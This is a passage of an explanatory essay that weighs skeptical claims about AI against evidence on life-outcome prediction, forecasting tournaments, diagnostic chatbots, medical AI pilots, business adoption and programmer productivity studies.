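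The organizers also tried a simple model that used only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and the same outcome, or a similar one, at age 9. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and every team made large errors on the same few families. So a better algorithm probably would not have helped much with the same data.

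The low scores for yes/no outcomes look worse than they are. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a later reanalysis, warns that R² is hard to compare between outcomes that differ in how common they are. Suppose a model correctly identifies the tenth of families whose risk of eviction is 24%, while the rest have a 4% risk. The overall rate is then 6%, as in the Challenge, and R² is only about 0.06. Such a model would be useful to a charity deciding where to offer help, but most of the families it singled out would not be evicted.

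### Bella, Charles and Hennessey

Some of the same researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people with identical data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error. Collecting more facts about each person can reduce the irreducible error, but it makes learning harder because fewer people share the same combination of facts. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes/no answers, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived.

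Several of the children's stories involve events that nobody could have recorded in time. Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last measurements at age 9, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Charles attended an online school, and the best algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4. He reported 1.75. During the term being predicted, he did his schoolwork in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from working there.

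In other cases the data were too crude. Hennessey said at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The algorithm predicted 2.71, but she reported 1.25.

Sara McLanahan, one of the Challenge's organizers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables. The interviews suggest that both are true. Better surveys might have captured Hennessey's home life, but a survey taken when Bella was nine could not have included what happened to her later.

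### Predicting deaths in Denmark

The main challenge to this pessimism comes from Denmark, which keeps detailed records on all its residents. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, respond directly to the Fragile Families result and write that with richer data "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". Their model, life2vec, uses the same kind of neural network as a language model. They built it in three steps:

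1. They turned each entry in the labor and health registers from 2008 to 2015, such as a salary payment or a hospital diagnosis, into a short "sentence" of coded words. They then arranged each person's sentences by date.
2. They hid some of the words and trained the model to fill them in, using the records of about 2.3 million people.
3. They trained it further to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after January 1, 2016.

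Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that life2vec was more than 78% accurate. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* gives 78.8% and shows that this is balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on people who died and its accuracy on people who survived. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure. A model that used only age and sex scored 55.5%, and the best rival neural network scored 77.8%.

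Balanced accuracy is a poor guide to what a prediction means for one person, because few people of that age die within four years. Suppose 4% of a group of 10,000 die, and the model correctly classifies 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. It flags 312 of the 400 people who die, but also 2,112 of the 9,600 who survive, so only about 13% of the people it flags will die (312 out of 2,424). The model's other published scores suggest that it flags fewer survivors than this, which would put the figure nearer 20%.

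Salganik told Scientific American that guessing everyone will survive is already quite accurate. In the example, that guess would be right 96% of the time. But it identifies nobody at risk, while the people life2vec flags are about eleven times as likely to die as the rest. An insurer or a public health agency could use that difference, even though it doesn't establish whether any one person will die.

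The supplement also allows a rough comparison with the Fragile Families Challenge. It reports a correlation of 0.41 between predicted and actual deaths. Squaring this gives an R² of about 0.17 for a forecast that uses only the model's yes/no answers, close to the Challenge's best results for grades and hardship. For emigration, which is much more a matter of choice, the correlation is 0.17 and the R² about 0.03, though the rarity of emigration lowers that figure. Savcisens and colleagues had records on millions of people and a far more powerful method than most of the 160 teams, but their model still left most of the variation unexplained.

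Death may also be easier to predict than behavior, because it often follows an illness that doctors have already recorded. In that respect, the task is close to diagnosing a condition a patient already has. However, a version trained only on labor records still reached 76.4%, so health records were not essential. The model identified fewer deaths the further ahead they were. In a 2023 preprint of the article, Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died although the model had rated their risk as very low. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack.

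Language models can also make predictions from what people write. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a 2025 study, used essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958. Its predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. This is impressive for a few pages of text, but cognitive ability is a lasting trait, not a future event. Beating genetic data or an expert is also much easier than predicting one person's education accurately. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to today's pupils.

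### Better than a judge?

In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, a response to the book, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht objects that somebody has to decide who gets bail, and that a judge who does so is also making a prediction. He argues that human judgments are inconsistent and biased too, and that predictive AI usually improves on them.

A well-known study of bail supports him. As Lundberg and colleagues report, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that having a machine learning model decide bail instead of judges could cut the number of people held before trial by 40%, while reducing racial disparities and not increasing crime. Narayanan told his MIT audience that the tools courts use are less than 70% accurate, "only slightly more accurate than the flip of a coin".

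Both men can be right. In an invented group of 1,000 defendants, 200 would commit a crime if released. Judges detain 250 people, including 75 of the 200. A model picks only 150 people to detain, also including 75 of the 200. Either way, 125 people commit crimes, but using the model sends 100 fewer people to jail. Yet half of the people the model picks would not have committed a crime, so its predictions could never justify a claim to know what a given defendant will do.

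Kleinberg's 40% figure is an estimate, not an experimental result, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if judges had released them. More data would not fully solve this problem. The estimate also rests on the assumption that courts would follow the model's recommendations.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a good prediction does not necessarily lead to a good decision. The kidney system could have estimated survival perfectly and still rewarded people for neglecting their health. They also describe the insurer Allstate's 2013 plan to set prices in Maryland with predictive AI. People over 62 were heavily overrepresented on the resulting list of customers facing large increases. The software may have correctly detected that older people are less likely to shop around. Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory.

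These are good reasons to be careful about how institutions use predictions. But they don't support the claim that predictive AI does not work, because in both examples accurate predictions would leave the problem in place or make it worse.

The skeptics' claim about individual lives has held up. Neither competition entries using thousands of variables nor models using national register data can predict with confidence how one person's life will go, partly because events after the prediction affect the outcome. But "does not work" is too strong if it means that weak predictions have no practical value, since they can still improve on a human decision.

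### AI against the best human forecasters

The book's claim extends beyond individuals. According to the chapter summaries in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that predictions of pandemics and of the success of books and films cannot improve steadily the way weather forecasts have. According to Science News, the book also covers tools that are supposed to predict civil wars. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the future in general is hard to predict and that "AI doesn't change this fact".

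Language models have since become much better at forecasting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Its questions come from databases of economic figures, share prices and armed conflicts, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

The basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²), so lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that leading models' scores improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year. The institute expected them to match superforecasters around November 2026.

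AI systems matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores on an index where 100 is perfect and assigning every event a 50% chance scores 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

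Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the newer questions but admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown. *The copier line*, an independent analysis, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price available to them and that none demonstrably beat it.

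Tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the first problem because the bots and a team of professional forecasters answer the same new questions each time. The organizers also hide the professionals' answers from the bots. In the table, a negative score means the ten best bots together did worse than the professionals.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Clear win for the professionals |
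|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead in these tournaments as evidence for its side, but that lead has almost disappeared. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. By summer only four did, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considers them close.

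AI forecasting still has weak spots. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Governments often need answers to these questions most. Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September.

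### Why elections are easier than lives

Success at these tournaments does not carry over to predicting one person's future, because the two tasks differ in three ways.

World events leave a large public record. Before an election, a model can read polls, news reports, expert commentary and betting odds, which already combine the judgment of thousands of people. It has no published odds to draw on when predicting whether a particular child will drop out of school.

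The forecasts also cover shorter periods. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament covered events between January and May, while the Fragile Families data ended six years before the outcomes being predicted. Over a few weeks, a forecaster can often do well by assuming that little will change, and Metaculus instructs its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo.

Finally, accidents that shape individual lives tend to cancel out in a large population. The death of Bella's father changed her life, but it had no visible effect on the country's graduation rate. Similarly, if 100,000 people each voted by flipping a coin, nobody could predict any single vote, but the result would almost always fall within about 0.3 percentage points of 50%. Real voters react to the same news, so their choices don't cancel out as completely, and elections can still surprise everyone.

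The claim partly holds for world events. The future remains hard to predict, since both superforecasters and the best AI systems are closer to a coin flip than to perfect foresight on ForecastBench's index, and these tests provide little evidence about predicting hit films or the next pandemic. But any suggestion that AI can't forecast world events as well as skilled people is out of date.

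## Can chatbots do the work of doctors?

Like text generators, doctors make predictions, but they also have to question patients, examine them and win their trust. In the fourth chapter of *The AI Con*, "If It Quacks Like a Doc", Bender and Hanna use medicine as an example of professional work that text generators can only imitate.

In the opening chapter, Bender and Hanna discuss the promise that AI will bring medical care and therapy to people who lack good access to them. They call this and similar promises "by and large, AI hype", and say that a few companies stand to get rich by replacing good services with "artificial facsimiles". The jacket of the British edition gives "LOL" as the answer to whether AI will replace everyone's jobs, even those of doctors.

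In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of the book, Bender and Hanna argue that chatbots seem able to diagnose illness because they imitate language, but "it's not the words that matter, but the actual thought that goes into them". They add that the relationships people build through those words matter too.

Their argument involves three separate questions. Researchers can test whether a chatbot's diagnoses are right by using cases with known answers, but they need a trial with real patients to find out whether patients end up healthier. Test scores can't settle whether a service should replace a doctor, because that also depends on its cost, who answers for its mistakes and what people want from medical care.

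### Help for radiologists

Bender and Hanna accept some medical AI. Their examples of "sensible" uses of machine learning include software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look.

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women supports their view. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without AI detected 73.8%. False alarms were no more common with AI.

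The trial provides less evidence about whether the women were better off. Finding a cancer early helps only if it would otherwise have done harm, and some cancers grow too slowly to do any. A better sign is the number of cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, because many of these grow fast. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

None of this counts against *The AI Con*, because the software analyzes images and radiologists stay in charge. A language model that makes diagnoses itself is a stronger test of the book.

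### Diagnosing a case step by step

Microsoft built such a system, MAI-DxO. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe an early version and the test they designed for it. Existing medical AI usually gets all the symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A doctor starts with much less and has to work out what to ask. The test imitates this:

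1. The system, or a human doctor, reads two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs.
2. It asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. If the file doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was a wrong turn.
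3. It commits to one diagnosis. Another model compares this with the published answer and accepts it if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.
4. A program adds up the cost of the visits and tests.

The 304 cases come from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks them because they are difficult and instructive.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, one chooses tests to tell them apart, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the cost and check for errors. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached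 the right diagnosis for $795.

*Science* published a newer version of the study in October 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly. General doctors got 36% right with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without them. MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47% on cases from American emergency departments, which are more typical of everyday medicine.

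The 36% is the fairer comparison for the hard cases, because doctors look things up in practice. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues banned outside help so that nobody could find the published cases online. But even 36% may understate what hospitals can do. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) notes that specialists or whole teams usually handle such cases, and that none took part.

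He adds that much of the improvement came from stronger language models, not from Microsoft's panel. The 2025 figures already suggested this. On its own, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases at an average cost of $7,850. Adding the panel and a budget raised that only to 79.9% but cut the average cost to about $2,400.

The scores are probably not the result of models memorizing the published answers. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended, and their system did about as well on these as on the others. Newer models may have been trained on those cases, so the check is weaker for the 2026 results.

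A more serious gap is that every patient in the hard cases is ill. Nori and colleagues concede that they could not measure how often their system diagnoses a disease in a healthy person. When a disease is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as they do among the people life2vec flags as likely to die.

The simulated patients are also unusually helpful, because the gatekeeper answers truthfully and in clinical language. A man who drank hand sanitizer on a hospital ward might well deny it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

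Other research also mostly favors the models. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes an earlier *Science* study in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency cases. epocrates suggests using such models for second opinions, especially early on, when doctors have little information. But doctors also need a good list of possible diseases at that stage. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which models usually got the final diagnosis right but were worse at producing that list.

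Bender and Hanna object to medical benchmarks on the grounds that building systems to pass multiple-choice exams is a poor way to make useful medical technology. This objection carries less weight here, because MAI-DxO had no list of answers to choose from and had to gather the evidence itself. Their point about thought doesn't help them much with diagnosis either, since a patient with a fungal lung infection needs a drug that treats it, whether or not any thought went into the diagnosis. If the claim is that text generators can only imitate diagnosis, it no longer holds for written cases.

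### When patients describe their own symptoms

When a patient uses a chatbot on their phone, no gatekeeper mediates between them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested this situation with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and imagined being the patient. They then named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

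Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of them searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names it when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
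| Model mentions it while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant includes it in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than this. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot.

The exchange broke down in two places. The second row is on average about 26 percentage points lower than the first, largely because people left out facts that the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors learn to draw such details out of patients, who often can't tell which ones matter.

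At least another 34 points were lost between the second row and the third, in cases where the right condition came up in the conversation but the participant didn't list it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than the models at separating correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

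Some of the advice was bad. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one model reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

The models' impressive result in the first row does not cover choosing the right course of action, the decision that matters most for safety. Even with the full scenario, the models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so participants were not to blame for every error. People using the models chose correctly at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

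Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their results also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. This is a reason for caution about MAI-DxO, whose gatekeeper is also a language model. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told the University of Oxford (2026) that medical AI needs testing with a wide range of real users, much as new drugs need clinical trials.

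The study's main weakness is its age. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and none of the three models was a reasoning model. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether ordinary users would benefit. A current model might ask more follow-up questions, or state the most likely diagnosis clearly enough that users wouldn't miss it.

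Nobody seems to have rerun the experiment with 2026 models. The closest work is a partial replication of a different study, on how well chatbots judge the urgency of a case. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, with both exam-style questions and messages phrased as a patient might write them. The format affected how often the models appeared to fail, so some alarming results may come from how researchers phrase the questions. But the messages were scripted, so the test couldn't show whether a worried person would leave out the vital symptom.

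*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that models still cannot safely decide alone how urgently a new patient needs care. It points out that even the sparse early information in a diagnostic test can come from physicians' notes, in which case a professional has already done part of the work.

Bender and Hanna's claim therefore holds up for the chatbots of 2024 when ordinary people use them. We can't judge it for current chatbots until someone tests them in the same way. Bender and Hanna's emphasis on relationships looks better supported here than it did for diagnosis, because much of the failure lay in the conversation rather than in medical knowledge. The failure may not be permanent, since developers can train and measure how well chatbots ask questions and give clear advice.

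### Alleged harms from medical advice

Bean's participants were acting, so bad advice could not hurt them, but real users may have been harmed. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

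The courts have yet to rule on these allegations. Even if the states prove every case, the suits can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good, because that would require knowing how many people got useful advice and what all of them would have done without a chatbot. The suits do matter for anyone who wants to offer chatbots as a substitute for doctors, because a chatbot with a high average score may still be unsafe if its rare failures are deadly.

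### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Regulators have begun to let AI make a few medical decisions. On October 5, 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which software from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how the oversight loosens in stages:

| Patients | What physicians check |
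|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Decisions, after the fact |
| 501 onward | A weekly sample |

The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but those patients had prescriptions to begin with.

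The stages are likely to catch frequent mistakes but much less likely to catch rare ones. If 3% of prescriptions were wrong and physicians noticed every error, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients. If only 0.5% were wrong, the chance would be about 39%, rising to 92% by the 500th patient. Those odds may be acceptable for acne cream, but a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand would need a far larger trial.

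By choosing acne, Utah also avoids much of what went wrong in Bean's study. Most people with acne know what they have, and they rarely have to decide whether to call an ambulance. The pilot shows that one state will accept AI in place of a routine visit when the task is narrow and mistakes are unlikely to be serious. It is too new to show how the patients will do.

### Whether AI should replace doctors

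Giving the AI to doctors and letting them decide worked in the Swedish trial, but it doesn't always work. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. In another, a language model helped physicians only slightly with diagnosis and did better alone than they did with its help. Doctors can misjudge when to trust a program, just as patients can. A doctor using AI is therefore not automatically the safest choice, and hospitals need to test the combination as well as the software.

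Bender and Hanna's deeper objection would remain even if the software were excellent. They expect powerful people to keep their human doctors while everyone else gets the "shoddy facsimiles". They note that Greg Corrado, Google's head of health AI, said he wouldn't want the company's Med-PaLM system to be part of his own family's care. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says she doesn't want a future in which people deal with screens instead of each other. That is a preference about how to live, so it can't be scored as a capability claim.

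Microsoft's case for medical AI starts from the shortage of doctors. Сизов reports that Dominic King, a vice president at Microsoft AI, calls the growing gap between supply and demand for medical expertise the biggest problem in health care. For someone who can't get an appointment, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine rather than a doctor. In 2024, Bean's control group was in roughly that position, relying on what its members already had at home, and it did at least as well as the people with chatbots.

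## Would AI change jobs, output and profits?

Bender and Hanna's doubts about medical chatbots are part of a broader claim about work. In Next Big Idea Club's *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain, and the Planet*, they write that AI will not take people's jobs but will make those jobs "a lot worse". Hanna told GeekWire that these tools rarely replace a whole job. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna write that AI threatens stable careers and replaces them with gig work. They also doubt that AI is a sound business. After describing investments in OpenAI, Inflection AI and Anthropic, they write that such startups chase money "frequently without any clear path to robust monetization".

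Marcus's predictions for 2024 included "modest lasting corporate adoption" and modest profits. In an April 2026 Fortune article headlined "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)", he was still skeptical that AI would soon take people's jobs.

*Power and Progress* (2023), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, makes the most developed economic argument, though it is not one of the six main books. Acemoglu and Johnson use the term "so-so automation" for technology that replaces workers without making production much cheaper. A self-checkout machine, for example, replaces a cashier but leaves the scanning to the customer. They expected much of AI to be like this, with small gains in productivity and real losses for workers.

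### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu put a number on the gains in a 2024 working paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. A cost saving raises the productivity of the whole economy only in proportion to the share of the economy it affects, so he multiplied a share of tasks by an average saving:

1. AI could do or speed up tasks that make up about 19.9% of the economy.
2. Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of the economy (0.199 × 0.23).
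3. On those tasks, AI saves about 27% of labor costs. Labor is a little over half of all costs, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
4. Productivity therefore rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66% over ten years.

That is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the total to about 0.53% because the experiments behind the 27% covered tasks that are easy to learn.

The 23% is now the input most open to doubt. It comes from a study of how often a firm would save money by building a computer vision system for a visual task instead of paying people to do it. A language model can do thousands of different tasks without a new system for each, and the study came out before agents could do long pieces of work. If half of the exposed tasks became profitable to automate and everything else stayed the same, the gain would be 1.4%, or 2.9% if all of them did. The 27% is dated too, since it is an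 average from two experiments with early chatbots. Acemoglu also left out any gains from faster scientific research, which he didn't expect to matter much within ten years.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's method with an adoption timeline based on earlier technologies. It projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, more than twice Acemoglu's estimate, and warns that the data on AI's early effects are limited. His estimate cannot be scored before 2034.

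### How many businesses use AI

The best official evidence on adoption is a U.S. Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the early results, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) gives the latest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, weights the answers by number of employees. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

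| Measure | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, to produce goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| Same question | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| US businesses, in any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| Same question | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Same question, weighted by employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Firms of the executives surveyed in four countries | Published February 2026 | 69% |

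The reported share of businesses using AI jumped from about 10% to 17.3% because the Census Bureau changed its question, not because more businesses had started using AI. In November 2025, the Bureau stopped asking only about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping. The share rises to 32% when larger employers count for more, because most American businesses are very small and a simple count gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank.

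Small changes in the survey's results can mislead. In September 2025 an investment firm published a chart showing that AI use among companies with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14% to 12%, and some readers took it as a sign that companies were giving up on AI. Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new wording, the share for these companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to almost 41% in October. The next results may be harder to interpret, because since October 19 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.

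Businesses have also predicted their own adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, around 9% said they planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption in June matched this. In early 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share using AI passed that range by October.

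Consumer numbers are much larger. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 800 million a year earlier. But user counts don't measure how much people use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it regularly, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Marcus's forecast that lasting adoption would be modest has partly held up. In 2024, only about one American business in twenty used AI to produce goods or services, and adoption is still shallow in many firms. If he meant that most firms would try AI and drop it, that has not happened.

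### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA, is the most quoted evidence that companies get little from AI. It reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

The 95% figure would be lower if it counted only organizations that had run a pilot. According to the report, 60% of organizations had evaluated an AI tool built for a particular business task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a measurable effect. So 95% had not succeeded with such a tool, but most of those had never run a pilot. Among those that had, one in four succeeded (5 out of 20), which is not unusual for new business software.

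The figure also leaves out general chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the same report, about 40% of organizations had deployed these, and employees at over 90% of companies used personal AI tools for work. The sample of business leaders was drawn from a few conferences, so it was not random, and the researchers looked for effects only about six months after a pilot. They also belong to a project that develops infrastructure for AI agents, so they had some interest in finding that existing tools fall short.

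Yotzov and colleagues' survey is a better source for a similar conclusion. About nine in ten of the executives surveyed said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their own firm in the previous three years. They were reporting no noticeable effect, which is different from reporting a failed investment. A firm that spends a few hundred dollars a month on chatbots may save a little time without the effect showing up in its accounts.

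### Revenue and profit

Anthropic is a good test of Bender and Hanna's financial doubts because they named the company. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to a securities filing that *Fortune* reported on in November 2026. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter. It spent about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue and blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The net loss was far larger, $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. Such charges usually grow when a company becomes more valuable, so this one is poor evidence that the business is failing.

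The operating loss doesn't prove failure either. A growing AI developer pays to develop next year's models while it is still paying for the ones it sells today, so it can lose money overall even if each sale covers its own cost. Customers may still benefit from what they buy when the developer loses money. But revenue doesn't prove that they do, since some are startups spending investors' money and others may cancel after a trial year.

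The roughly $895 billion in future spending commitments listed in the filing is a more serious reason for doubt. That is about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year. The company can meet these commitments only if sales keep growing for a long time, so the slowdown in the third quarter matters more than the small operating loss.

The claim that these companies had no clear path to revenue is overtaken, at least for Anthropic. It held up better for Inflection AI, whose co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had already left to run Microsoft's AI division by the time *The AI Con* came out. Marcus's forecast of modest profits is upheld so far for the companies that build the models, but it is too early to score whether they will earn lasting profits.

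### Experiments with programmers

Programmers adopted AI early, and their tools record nearly everything they do, so most of the best research on productivity is about them.

METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, and the developer recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster. This gap is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

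The result is sound for those developers and tools, but the margin of error ran from 2% to 39%. The setting also suited AI badly, because the developers already knew their code very well and a tool new to it could add little.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this time AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, and by 4% for the new ones. The margins of error for both estimates include zero.

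Becker and colleagues consider these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although METR paid $50 an hour (down from $150 in the first study). Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours if AI could finish them in two.

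Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that take ten hours each by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other five, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

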